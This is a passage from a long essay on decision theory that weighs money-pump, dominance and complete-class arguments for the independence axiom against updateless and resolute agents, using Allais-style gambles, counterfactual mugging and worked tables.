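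Thornley pointed out in the comments that this isn't right on the usual definition of a money pump, where an agent that knows the whole decision problem in advance still pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that works on agents with foresight. In the switch example, the switch starts at B, and before the toss the exploiter offers to lock it there for a penny. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, it may move the switch to A for free. The agent can see that it would do so, so refusing amounts to holding 2A. Paying gives it 2B less a penny, which it prefers, so it pays. But it could have had 2B for nothing by refusing and then leaving the switch alone.

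With the preferences above, the three kinds of agent behave as follows.

| Agent | Switch starts at A | Switch starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and doesn't foresee its later choice | Pays to move it to B, then pays to move it back after tails | Refuses the lock, then moves it to A after tails |
| Updates and plans around its later choice | Leaves it at A | Pays to lock it at B |
| Follows the policy that was best before the toss | Pays once and leaves it at B | Refuses the lock and leaves it at B |

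The essay now has a footnote accepting Thornley's correction that sophisticated choosers are exploitable in a way that resolute ones are not. This makes the defence of independence-breaking preferences narrower than it first appeared. Looking ahead doesn't protect the agent from exploitation, so it has to be willing to leave the switch at B after seeing tails.

Allais's original gambles need a different money pump. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. We can't infer from these choices how they would rank the parts of the gambles that differ, so we can't set up Hammond's tree directly.

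Gustafsson has a fair coin decide which of the two choices the agent will face. In each, the exploiter charges a small fee for the option the agent prefers. An agent that updates pays the fee whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, this policy gives a 50% chance of 1 million, a 5% chance of 5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, less the fee. Taking the other option in either case gives the same chances with no fee.

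The trick also works on the Ellsberg paradox, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays 100 dollars on red to one that pays the same on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If a fair coin decides which of these choices they face, the two bets they prefer together give an even chance of 100 dollars whatever colour is drawn, and so do the two they reject. Elga and Gustafsson's *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (March 2026) makes the broader claim that, under very general conditions, any agent who is averse to unknown odds or drawn to them is open to a money pump.

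An updateless agent would not pay the fee in either of these coin games, because it compares whole policies before the toss and can see that paying gains it nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* explicitly says that its pumps need Decision-Tree Separability, a principle that rules such agents out. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at some point can't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. The book defends the principle in a separate chapter, against the view that a rational agent can stick to its plan.

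### Garrabrant's claim about every argument for utility

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks the problem is general. In a December 2022 LessWrong comment, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, he picked out the step where Yudkowsky's agent updates on the coin. He wrote that, as far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that an agent stops caring about the worlds in which its observation went differently. Updateless agents still care about those worlds. He concluded that the discovery of updatelessness should have made people realise that utility theory was wrong. He meant this as a claim about the theory itself, which is much stronger than saying that humans don't happen to have utility functions.

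His replies to questions were more guarded. He used "updateless" to mean anything that doesn't condition on its observations and forget the other worlds, and "UDT" to mean one specific proposal. He noted that UDT could take any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that breaks independence, and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest. He was confident only that someone convinced by this style of argument for independence should probably also be convinced by arguments for updating, and so end up with an agent that wants to change how it makes decisions.

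One reader found the idea very surprising. Once an agent has made an observation, it can't affect the worlds where the observation went differently, and it seemed crazy to the reader to base an action on something the action can't affect. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as when copies of the agent make correlated decisions or when the agent has committed itself in advance, but Yudkowsky's coin toss involves nothing like that.

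Garrabrant answered that the argument about the coin toss relies on ignoring the branch that didn't happen, which people refuse to do in other cases. He didn't mean that such cases bear on the coin toss directly. But if ignoring that branch is sometimes wrong, we should at least be open to agents that never ignore it, and those agents might not have utility functions.

This reply shows less than Garrabrant originally claimed. Paying Omega makes sense because the agent's policy after tails changes how much it gets after heads. In Yudkowsky's game, the agent gets nothing after heads, regardless of what it would do after tails. So we can accept the case for paying Omega and replace separability with a narrower principle: an agent should ignore a branch that didn't happen when its choice doesn't affect what happens in that branch. An agent that follows this principle can still pay Omega. It also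 ignores $C$ in Hammond's tree, because $C$ is the same under both plans. Ignoring $C$ is the only step in the proof that uses separability, so the narrower principle and dynamic consistency still lead to independence. We would need some reason other than counterfactual mugging to reject the narrower principle.

The argument from self-binding carries over to the switch game in a limited way. An agent that prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A would like to lock the switch at B before the toss, much as an agent that expects Omega would like to commit itself to paying. But the prospect of meeting Omega gives even agents with ordinary expected-utility preferences a reason to commit. In the switch game, an expected-utility agent that updates never wants to bind itself, because it knows that it will still want to follow its earlier plan after the toss. Only an agent that already violates independence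 can gain from binding itself. Self-binding therefore helps such an agent act on its preferences, but it gives other agents no reason to adopt them.

In the same discussion, Nesov argued that we can judge whether an agent's decisions are coherent only by comparing several of them, and an agent that picks one policy from a fixed prior makes only one. We could ask what it would choose if most of its policies suddenly became unavailable and it updated on that fact, but this doesn't actually happen to it. The calibration questions used to construct $u$ are similarly hypothetical. Garrabrant agreed that UDT doesn't really set us up to talk about coherence, which makes it odd that people formulate it with expected utility. Nesov thought that any decision theory needs some notion of coherence and that updatelessness lacks one, so he didn't take this as support for the updateless side. He thought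 neither side's view was complete enough to refute the other.

### Keeping to the plan

Economists and philosophers had defended agents that keep to their plans well before anyone proposed UDT. In 1989, Mark Machina argued that separability shouldn't be imposed on someone who breaks independence. For such a person, the parts of a gamble interact, so the appeal of 1B depends on what other risks came with it. After tails, the coin can no longer leave the person with nothing, but Machina held that having borne that risk can still matter, much as a meal someone has already eaten affects what they want to eat next. On this view, someone who holds 1B after facing a 50% chance of nothing isn't in the same position as someone who was simply offered 1B.

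Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* followed in 1990. As *On The Independence Axiom* describes it, McClennen's resolute chooser evaluates the entire decision tree before any uncertainty is resolved, picks the best plan, and carries it out without reevaluating it. The plan may at some point require an action that looks worse than an available alternative. The essay compares this to keeping a commitment that was worth making but has since become burdensome.

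Resolute choice and updateless choice both recommend leaving the switch at B in the switch game, but for different reasons. The resolute agent leaves it there because it adopted a plan to do so. A commenter under the essay disliked this because it requires a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy. Such a moment is much easier to find in a toy problem, which begins when the game begins, than in a life. An agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails has no earlier plan to stick to. An updateless agent in that position still asks which policy would have been best by its prior, so it needs the right prior, but it doesn't matter when it started thinking about the problem.

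### Gustafsson's dilemma

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers and rejects six accounts of how resolute choice might work. Thornley thought the essay hadn't addressed these objections, and condensed the main ones into a dilemma. If the agent still prefers to deviate when the time comes to carry out the plan, then carrying it out goes against its own preferences. If it no longer prefers to deviate, its preferences have changed, and that doesn't defend the ones it had before.

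In the first possibility in the switch game, the coin has landed tails and the agent would rather have 1A, but it leaves the switch at B because that was the plan. The book objects that the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about, so if it prefers 1A all things considered, nothing is left to count in favour of 1B. A defender might say that following the plan is still better for the agent than never having adopted it. But the agent can no longer choose never to have adopted the plan, and it can still choose 1A, which it prefers to 1B.

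The second possibility is that adopting the plan makes the agent prefer 1B. The book replies that if an agent has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation, that is evidence against the original preferences. Also, if the agent can change its preferences at will, this is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree, and the exploiter can attach a cost to it. The same applies to an agent that escapes by making itself unable to deviate, since in the original game it could move the switch back.

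The essay argued that the agent neither acts against its preferences nor revises them, because its preference was about the whole plan all along. Before the toss, the agent ranked "leave it at B" above "move it back". After tails it ranks them in the same order, because it is still comparing whole policies. Its preference for 1A over 1B applies to another situation, in which there was no toss. One commenter asked in what sense such an agent prefers 1A at all, if it picks 1B when given the chance. Another answered that it would pick 1A if the two were the only options in a one-off decision.

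*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a similar answer, in which the agent cares about how it reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. It might prefer 1A to 1B, but still prefer "1B, having stuck to the plan" to "1A, having abandoned it". The book objects that the agent's reasons for adopting the plan are no longer relevant, and that having adopted it isn't itself a reason for anything. An agent that cares about options it no longer has is being moved by sunk costs. The book acknowledges that this objection restricts what a rational agent may want, which a purely formal decision theory wouldn't do.

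The complaint about past plans has less force against an updateless agent, which doesn't care whether it ever adopted a plan. The agent still has to explain why the heads branch should affect its choice between 1A and 1B when it can't change anything there. Insisting that the branch can't matter only reasserts separability, which won't persuade someone who has rejected it. But the whole-plan answer also gives defenders of separability little reason to change their minds. Stable preferences that are consistent over time are enough to escape the dilemma, but the answer doesn't explain why anyone should have them.

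A commenter under the essay argued for separability on the grounds that an agent without it sometimes passes up an option that would satisfy its preferences better than the one it takes. The commenter thought this was much the same fault as being money-pumped, and found it strange to insist on avoiding one while tolerating the other. The whole-plan agent can reply that it passes up nothing, because it ranks leaving the switch at B as the better policy. It can add that the sophisticated agent pays a penny for a lottery it could have had for free. Each looks wasteful by the other's standard, because they disagree about whether to judge options before or after the toss.

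### Are there good reasons to break independence?

So far the defence shows only that an agent could violate independence without being exploited. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that rational agents often will violate it, partly because several research programmes have relaxed the axiom, including rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory. Thornley objected that, as he recalled, both theories were meant to describe how people actually choose, so they can't show that the axiom is too strict as a standard for how people should choose. He noted that Lara Buchak does defend a rank-dependent theory as a standard of rationality. The author replied that it was still striking how many programmes had relaxed the same axiom. That is some evidence that people find independence hard to follow, which Allais had already shown.

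The essay's main example comes from ergodicity economics, an approach developed by Ole Peters and his collaborators in which an agent judges a gamble by how fast its wealth would grow over time. Suppose an agent can repeatedly stake all its wealth on a coin toss that raises that wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so in a typical long run the agent loses about 5% a round. An agent that cares about long-run growth therefore refuses to stake everything. According to the essay, this agent is resolute in McClennen's sense and violates independence.

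Several commenters doubted the second claim. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also refuses, since

$$\tfrac12\log1.5+\tfrac12\log0.6<0,$$

and it maximises expected utility. The author answered that the two agents part ways when each round adds or subtracts a fixed sum of money. Ergodicity economics then treats gains and losses linearly, and the logarithmic agent remains averse to risk. If the common component $C$ changes from one kind of process to the other, the growth-maximising agent can reverse its preference between $A$ and $B$. But the author also said that the agent's preferences aren't over lotteries on final wealth alone, because they take account of the process that produces the wealth. In that case, whether the agent breaks independence depends on whether we count the process as part of the outcome.

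Another commenter noticed that the example doesn't show a failure of separability. Expected-utility agents also stick to their plans, so the essay would need a case in which the growth-maximising agent follows its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated its options afresh. The bets that multiply wealth aren't such a case. If the same bet is offered every round, betting the same fraction of wealth maximises long-run growth after a win or a loss, so an agent that started from scratch each round would make the same choices.

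The Allais preferences do supply such a case, as the switch game shows. The essay defends them by saying that an agent should consider its total risk. If $C$ is a large safety net, the agent can gamble with the rest, and if $C$ is worth little, it should be careful. The same commenter observed that people do the reverse in Allais's gambles, taking the safe option when the common component is an 89% chance of 1 million dollars and the risky one when it is an 89% chance of nothing. Another reader objected to the essay's illustration, in which the agent gets $C$ with 90% probability and otherwise might take a gamble that doubles or halves its wealth. The reader pointed out that this gamble carries a 5% chance of halving the agent's wealth whatever $C$ is.

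The essay's second explanation fits what people do much better. Someone who gives up a certain million and ends up with nothing will know that they could have had the million, whereas someone who was probably going to get nothing anyway has less to regret. Thornley agreed that choosing on this basis could be rational, but he thought that getting nothing with extra disappointment is a different outcome from simply getting nothing. If so, these preferences don't violate independence.

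## Arguments for independence that do not assume updating

Hammond's tree and the money pumps rely on the agent choosing again after a coin has landed. An updateless agent chooses once, from its prior, so an argument for independence has to apply to that one choice. Four arguments for expected utility might do this, but none establishes independence without assuming something close to it. The last one still constrains an updateless agent more than it first appears to.

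### Choosing among lookup tables

Fallenstein used to find it hard to rule out an agent that breaks independence only in situations where nobody can exploit it. *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility* (Fallenstein, 2012) answers that exploitation isn't the main issue, because the axioms describe what it takes to have a consistent direction in which to steer the future.

A perfect reasoner could work out what to do in every conceivable situation and write the answers in a lookup table, which amounts to a policy. Its only choice would then be which table to use. Humans can't do this, so Fallenstein imagines a genie (in effect, an AI) that can survey all the tables and pick the best one according to a formula its owner has written. Fallenstein wrote the post to prepare for a series on updateless reasoning.

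The formula ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and an outcome can't depend on which agent is in control. Otherwise two AIs with the same formula could come into conflict, for example because each wants to be the one that could blow up the Earth. The formula's owner must also be indifferent between actions that give the same distribution over outcomes, which Fallenstein calls "not at all a mild assumption".

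The case for independence starts with a bet on a fair coin that Omega will toss on Saturday. You get $10,000 if you correctly bet on heads, $100 if you correctly bet on tails, and $1 if you are wrong. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case the game is off and you will probably get a science-fiction book instead. You would bet on heads if you knew Omega was still around, and you wouldn't care how you bet if you knew it had left. Since your bet doesn't affect whether Omega has left, you should bet on heads.

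This is much easier to accept than the independence axiom. The two bets differ only in that betting on heads gives a 48.5% chance of $10,000 and betting on tails gives a 48.5% chance of $100, so people with Allais's preferences would bet on heads too. To test the axiom, we need options that involve a trade-off. Suppose instead that there is no book, that Omega offers a choice between 1A and 1B from the switch game, and that there is a 50% chance Omega has left. By the same reasoning, anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should prefer 2A to 2B, but most people don't.

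Fallenstein also compares independence to a fact about evidence. The current probability of a hypothesis $H$ is the average of the probabilities it would have after each result of an experiment:

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E).$$

If one of two possible results would raise the probability and the other would leave it unchanged, the probability should already be higher. According to Fallenstein, the same goes for actions, so if one result would make an action more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find the action more attractive.

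The equation for probabilities follows from the definition of conditional probability. The matching equation for policies would be

$$V(f)=P(E)\,V(f\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,V(f\mid\text{not }E),$$

where $V(f\mid E)$ is the value of $f$ judged only by the worlds where $E$ happens. Expected utility satisfies this equation. Someone with Allais's preferences doesn't value policies this way, and the argument is supposed to show that they should.

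The comparison also assumes updating, because $V(f\mid E)$ is the value an updating agent would assign to $f$ after learning $E$. An updateless agent values every policy the same after learning any result as it did before, so it satisfies Fallenstein's principle trivially, whatever its preferences between lotteries.

We can avoid this by applying the axiom to the owner's formula instead of to an agent that learns. The genie might have to choose between any two lotteries, so the formula has to rank them all. That is a reason for the ranking to be complete and transitive. But a formula that isn't linear in probability can also rank every lottery, and it gives the same ranking each time the genie uses it. The owner would need another reason to choose a linear one.

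*On The Independence Axiom* accepts that independence is almost trivially true for a genie that surveys all possible histories from outside time, but objects that real agents face their decisions one after another. This objection doesn't help an updateless agent, which also surveys every history from its prior and picks a whole policy. The paper also concedes too much, because a genie that compares whole policies can still combine each policy's possible results in a way that isn't additive.

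Fallenstein doesn't think a coherent direction requires continuity, and shows that with finitely many outcomes, independence alone still gives a utility function for whatever the agent cares about most. For example, an agent might first minimise its chance of ending up with nothing and only then consider how much money it might have. Its utility function assigns 0 to ending up with nothing and 1 to every other outcome, and its other preferences only break ties.

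### Many gambles taken together

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected Utility Without the Independence Axiom*, drops independence and shows that an agent facing enough gambles should still mostly follow expected utility. He has to assume a utility scale, because he measures each gamble by its mean and standard deviation on that scale. A 99.999% chance of £1 has a tiny standard deviation if £1 has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, but a huge one if getting nothing has utility minus ten billion.

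Two assumptions replace the axiom.

- The agent values a narrow enough gamble at close to its mean. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is some $\delta>0$ such that the agent prefers any gamble with mean $\mu>0$ and standard deviation below $\delta\mu$ to getting $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$ for certain.
- The agent doesn't love risk. It never prefers a gamble with mean $\mu>0$ to getting $\mu$ for certain.

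Now suppose the agent will be offered $n$ independent gambles whose returns add up. Each has a mean of at least $\beta>0$ and a standard deviation below $K$. If the agent accepts them all, the mean of the total is at least $n\beta$, while its standard deviation is below $K\sqrt n$. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore below

$$\frac{K\sqrt n}{n\beta}=\frac{K}{\beta\sqrt n},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Once it is below $\delta$, the agent prefers accepting everything to getting $1-\varepsilon$ of the total mean for certain. If it refused gambles that made up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total mean, what remained would be no better than that certain amount. So it must accept nearly all of them.

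We can apply this to an agent that measures utility in dollars and expects to meet Omega many times, with a separate coin toss each time. In Nesov's version, a policy of paying has a mean of 4,950 dollars and a standard deviation of 5,050 for one meeting. For 100 meetings, the mean is 495,000 and the standard deviation is 50,500, about a tenth of the mean. Suppose the agent counts a gamble as narrow enough for $\varepsilon=0.05$ when the standard deviation is less than a tenth of the mean. Then from 105 meetings onwards, it must have a policy of paying in more than 95% of them, even if it would refuse to pay in a single meeting because of the risk.

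Armstrong notes that without independence we have to consider the lotteries as a whole, and an updateless agent does that anyway. This helps with an objection that *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) makes to arguments from long runs. A good series of choices can include bad ones, so showing that a series is good doesn't justify each choice in it. An updateless agent only has to justify the series, because it chooses the series as a whole.

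Easwaran also objects that a finite series never gives certainty. All 105 coins could land tails, and then paying every time would cost 10,500 dollars. An agent that only wants to make its worst result as good as possible would refuse every time, however many meetings there were. We need a principle that explains why a high probability of a good total matters more than a tiny probability of a terrible one, and Easwaran suspects that any such principle will amount to assuming expected utility. Armstrong's first assumption is such a principle. It is weaker than expected utility because it applies only to narrow gambles, but an agent concerned only with the worst case has no reason to accept it.

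The result also gives an agent that faces one large gamble little reason to accept independence. A commenter under Armstrong's post couldn't see how his criteria would rule out Allais's preferences, and the criteria do in fact allow them. An agent can choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A and still value a narrow gamble at close to its mean.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that returns often compound instead of adding up. In that case, Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to dollars, as with the bet that raises wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. But the logarithms of compounding returns do add up, so we could use the logarithm of wealth as the utility scale. The argument would then favour bets that raise the expected logarithm, which is still a form of expected utility. The choice of scale therefore matters a great deal, and Armstrong's assumptions don't determine it.

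### Trades between equally likely states

In his own argument for expected utility, Easwaran starts with probabilities and utilities, instead of deriving them from preferences as is usual, and asks what an agent that has them ought to prefer. For the probabilities, he points to arguments that degrees of belief should be as close to the truth as possible. These arguments don't depend on any theory of preference beyond dominance.

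His first principle, dominance, is that an agent should prefer one act to another if the first gives a better outcome in every state. His second principle, on trade-offs, is that the agent should be indifferent to making an act's outcome worse by some amount in one state and better by the same amount in another, equally probable state.

In counterfactual mugging, we can treat whole policies as acts. Paying gives 10,000 dollars after heads and a loss of 100 after tails. Refusing gives nothing either way. Assume again that utility is linear in dollars. Moving 5,050 dollars from heads to tails turns the first policy into

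$$(10{,}000,\,-100)\;\sim\;(4{,}950,\,4{,}950).$$

The result beats $(0,0)$ in both states, so the agent should pay. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent would prefer after seeing tails, and it would be the same if the agent never saw the coin.

The same method works whenever there are finitely many equally likely states. Repeated trades turn any act into one that gives the original act's average utility in every state, and dominance then ranks acts by these averages. If some states are more likely than others, we can split the states into equally likely parts. Easwaran proves the general result for all acts with finite expected utility on a single state space.

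The method also ranks some gambles with infinite expected utility. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the agent gets $2^n$ units of utility if this takes $n$ tosses. The Leningrad game gives one unit more than this for every $n$. Both games have infinite expected utility, but dominance still implies that the agent should prefer the Leningrad game when the same tosses settle both. To compare games played with different coins, Easwaran matches states that have the same probability.

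Easwaran requires an act to be better in every state because a weaker version of dominance can conflict with the trades. Suppose an infinitely thin dart is thrown at a line, and an act pays 2 if the dart hits the exact midpoint and nothing otherwise. The act is never worse than getting nothing and sometimes better, so the weaker version ranks it above getting nothing. But each half of the line has the same probability with or without the midpoint, so two trades can turn the act into one that always pays nothing. Easwaran would rather keep the trades and give up the weaker version of dominance.

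Independence comes from the trade-off principle, under which a trade is neutral however well off the agent already is in the two states, and whatever happens in the others. Someone with Allais's preferences can reject this principle. Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0, 1 million dollars is worth 10, and 5 million is worth 12. Then 1B gives 12 in nine out of ten equally likely states and 0 in the last. Moving 1.2 from each of the nine good states to the bad one leaves every state at 10.8, which beats 1A, which always gives 10. If someone accepts these utilities and still prefers 1A, they must think that at least one of the nine trades made things better. They could say the first one did, since it gave them something in the only state where they had nothing.

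Easwaran doesn't claim that this person is irrational. He suggests that a modified trade-off principle might allow for sensitivity to risk, and he sees it as an advantage that we can replace one principle without rebuilding the whole theory.

The argument also needs differences in utility to mean something before we consider any gambles, because the trades compare these differences. If the 12 and the 10 come from the agent's choices between lotteries, as they do in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, then we have already assumed independence. Easwaran leaves open what determines how much an agent values each outcome, and admits that the answer might lead back to the kind of theorem he wants to avoid.

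### Policies that nothing dominates

Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, wants an argument that doesn't depend on imaginary trades. Money pumps and similar arguments are criticisms of what an agent would do in games it may never play. Complete-class theorems concern only the options the agent has, and whether one of them would be better no matter which world is actual.

Suppose there are finitely many worlds, and each policy $f$ has a payoff $v_i(f)$ in world $i$. One policy dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every world and higher in at least one. The agent may also randomise between policies, in which case its payoff in each world is the average. Under these conditions, for any undominated policy there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the policy maximises

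$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(f).$$

The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs. Because the agent can randomise between policies, the line segment between any two available points is also available, so the available points form a convex set. If a policy is undominated, no available point lies in the region of points that improve on it. A flat surface can then separate the available points from that region, and its slope gives the weights.

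The argument requires that the agent can randomise. Suppose there are two worlds, and the available policies give utilities of $(2,2)$, $(1,10)$ and $(10,1)$ in them. No policy dominates $(2,2)$, but no weighting of the worlds makes it the best policy either. It does at least as well as $(1,10)$ only if the first world has a weight of at least 8/9, and at least as well as $(10,1)$ only if that weight is at most 1/9. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two policies, it can get an expected $(5.5,5.5)$, which dominates $(2,2)$.

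Some of the weights may be zero. A commenter gave the example of forecasting a coin toss with a penalty equal to the squared error. Predicting a zero chance of heads is undominated, since no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails. But this forecast is best only if heads has zero weight. Demski had originally claimed that all the weights would be positive, and corrected the post.

The theorem suits an updateless agent because Demski's decision rules are policies, functions from observations to actions, and their payoffs are never conditional on an observation. When the weights equal the prior and the payoffs are utilities, the weighted sum is the $V(f)$ of the earlier construction.

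But the theorem doesn't require the weights to equal the agent's prior, or to stay the same from one decision to the next. For example, an agent might maximise its worst payoff across two worlds and be allowed to randomise.

Its first menu contains $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$. It mixes them equally and gets $(5,5)$, since any other mixture gives less than 5 in one of the worlds. Its second menu contains $(8,2)$ and $(2,4)$. If it takes $(8,2)$ with probability $q$, it gets

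$$(2+6q,\;4-2q).$$

The first payoff rises with $q$ and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. They are equal at $q=1/4$, where the agent gets $(3.5,3.5)$.

No option on either menu dominates these choices, so weights exist for both. They are 1/2 and 1/2 for the first, and 1/4 and 3/4 for the second. The table shows the choices that follow from each pair of weights.

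| Weights | Best from (10,0) and (0,10) | Best from (8,2) and (2,4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | Any mixture; all score 5 | (8,2), which scores 5 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | (0,10), which scores 7.5 | Any mixture; all score 3.5 |

No single pair of weights fits both choices. The agent's choice from the first menu requires equal weights, but with equal weights it would take $(8,2)$ from the second. Even weights that fit a choice only make it one of many equally good options, so they don't explain why the agent picked that mixture.

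A commenter made the same complaint about the theorem in general, that we can find weights that fit a choice after it is made, even if they played no part in making it. Bargaining procedures, for example, can reach undominated results that are not uniquely best under any fixed weighting. Demski agreed. He also points out that the proof doesn't depend on the worlds being possibilities that an agent is uncertain about. If we replace the worlds with people, the theorem becomes the claim that an efficient group decision maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, and nobody would read those weights as probabilities.

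Averaging payoffs over the agent's own coin tosses brings independence in more directly, because it assumes that the agent already ranks those tosses by expected utility within each world. If the agent instead treats each result of its coin as a separate world and judges each option by its worst case across all of them, mixing $(10,0)$ with $(0,10)$ gains it nothing, because it could still end up with 0.

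Demski sketches a way to derive this averaging too. He puts the coins inside the worlds, so that each world splits into one version for each way the coins could land. He claims that any violation of independence can then be improved on without making any version worse.

The switch game shows what this requires. The setting makes no difference after heads, so if the agent prefers 1A to 1B, setting A looks at least as good everywhere and better after tails. But 1B is itself a lottery, so we can split the tails world again:

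| Setting | Heads | Tails, and 1B would win | Tails, and 1B would lose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Now neither setting dominates the other. Demski's claim holds only if we stop at the first split and have the agent evaluate the tails branch as if the heads branch had never been possible. Hammond's separability condition required the same thing.

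### One decision or several

The worst-case agent chooses $(5,5)$ from one menu and $(3.5,3.5)$ from the other, but nobody has shown that it will ever face both. If it faces only one, the conflict between the weights depends on a choice it never makes. This is Nesov's point that an agent that makes a single decision has no other decision for it to be coherent with.

The objection has less force when both menus appear in one problem. Suppose a fair coin decides which menu the agent gets, its payoffs in each world are averages over this coin as well, and it sees the menu before choosing. If it updates on the menu, it makes the choices described above and averages 4.25 in each world. It could do better with this policy:

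- From the first menu, take $(10,0)$ with probability 1/5 and $(0,10)$ with probability 4/5, which gives $(2,8)$.
- From the second menu, take $(8,2)$.

The average is 5 in both worlds. An updateless agent with the same worst-case rule would choose this policy from the start, because no other policy has a higher worst payoff. Equal weights now support both parts of the policy.

More generally, if an undominated policy covers several menus that each have positive probability, the same weights must support its choice from each menu. Otherwise the agent could give up a little in one world on one menu, gain more in that world on another, and come out ahead in both worlds. So an updateless agent does have the other parts of its own policy to be coherent with. This requirement covers every menu that its prior allows for, but it doesn't connect the choices the agent would make from different priors.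 With a prior that allows only the second menu, the worst-case agent goes back to choosing $(3.5,3.5)$.

The owner of Fallenstein's genie writes the formula without knowing which options the genie will have. If the owner can assign probabilities to the possible sets of options, the prior can include this uncertainty, and choosing the formula is then a choice of policy like any other. The same reasoning leads to a common set of weights for the situations the owner considers possible. It still doesn't show that the owner must rank lotteries by expected utility.

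*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, claims to prove the conclusion in its title. Its definition of reflective stability covers what the agent would do in every possible set-up for choosing a successor, so the agent must keep many decisions consistent, including ones it will never make. Someone who shares Nesov's doubt could accept the theorem and still ask why an agent with a fixed prior should care about set-ups that its prior gives zero probability.

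The worst-case agent also shows why Nesov himself considers the lack of coherence between decisions a flaw in pure updatelessness. Although we know everything this agent would do when offered the first menu, the weights that fit that choice give the wrong prediction for its choice from the second.

### What one choice reveals

Suppose we see an updateless agent choose one policy, and we know what lottery over outcomes each available policy produces. Can we tell whether the agent has an expected-utility function?

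Expected utility is linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to the outcomes, and any linear function of those probabilities is the expected utility for some $u$. So the chosen lottery is strictly optimal for some utility function exactly when some linear function gives it a higher value than every other available lottery. When there are finitely many lotteries, this happens exactly when the chosen one isn't a mixture of the others.

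We have to require a strict optimum because a function that gives all outcomes the same utility makes every policy optimal, so every choice would pass without that requirement.

If there are only two lotteries and they differ, either choice passes. An updateless agent with Allais's preferences leaves the switch at B, which amounts to choosing 2B over 2A. An agent that assigns utility 0 to nothing, 10 to 1 million and 12 to 5 million would do the same, since $0.45\times12=5.4$ is more than $0.5\times10=5$. Only the second agent would choose 1B over 1A, but neither faces that choice in the switch game, so they behave identically there.

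Suppose one policy brings about $X$ for certain, another brings about $Y$ for certain, and a third tosses a fair coin between them. The third has an expected utility of $\tfrac12u(X)+\tfrac12u(Y)$, which can't be higher than both $u(X)$ and $u(Y)$. An agent that strictly prefers the coin toss to both other policies therefore has no expected-utility function over these outcomes. Seeing the agent choose the coin toss isn't enough to show this, because it may have been indifferent.

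We could check by charging a penny for the toss. If the agent pays, and we assume it would rather have kept the penny, then it wasn't indifferent. Without that assumption, its choice passes the test again, because "$X$ and a penny poorer" is an outcome that no other policy can produce. If we give that outcome a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0, paying for the toss is the unique best policy. The same method works for any policy that might lead to an outcome no other policy can.

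## Representing an agent whose preferences break independence

An updateless agent that strictly prefers a coin toss to either of its results has no expected-utility function. It can still rank policies by a number, but that number isn't an average over worlds, so the agent can't judge what to do after one observation without knowing what its policy does after the others.

### What is left without the axiom

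*On The Independence Axiom* cites a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu to show that an agent that satisfies the other axioms still has a preference functional. This is a continuous function $V$ on the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, with $V(L)\ge V(M)$ exactly when the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. Each policy, combined with the prior, produces one lottery, so an updateless agent can choose the policy whose lottery has the highest $V$.

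Debreu's theorem requires a somewhat stronger form of continuity than the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If a sequence of lotteries approaches a limit and the agent likes every lottery in the sequence at least as much as $L$, then it must like the limit at least as much as $L$, and the same must hold for "at most as much". The agent described earlier that looks at the money only to break ties violates this condition, and no assignment of a single number to each lottery can represent its ranking.

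Suppose the agent always likes a lottery more when probability moves from the worst outcome to the best. Then we can find $V$ by calibration. For each lottery $L$, we ask what chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise) the agent likes exactly as much as $L$, and use that chance as $V(L)$. We have to ask about every lottery because, without independence, we can't just ask about each outcome and average the answers.

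A formula can save us the trouble if we're willing to assume one. In John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, from 1982, the agent distorts the probabilities before averaging. If a lottery gives a prize $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, and nothing has utility 0, its value is $w(p)\,u(x)$, where $w$ is an increasing function with $w(0)=0$ and $w(1)=1$. As an illustration, let 1 million dollars have a utility of 10 and 5 million a utility of 12, and let $w(p)=p/(2-p)$. These choices reproduce the preferences of the agent in the switch game:

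| Lottery | Value | Chance of 5 million the agent likes equally |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1A: 1 million for certain | 10.00 | 0.909 |
| 1B: 90% chance of 5 million | 9.82 | 0.900 |
| 2A: 50% chance of 1 million | 3.33 | 0.435 |
| 2B: 45% chance of 5 million | 3.48 | 0.450 |

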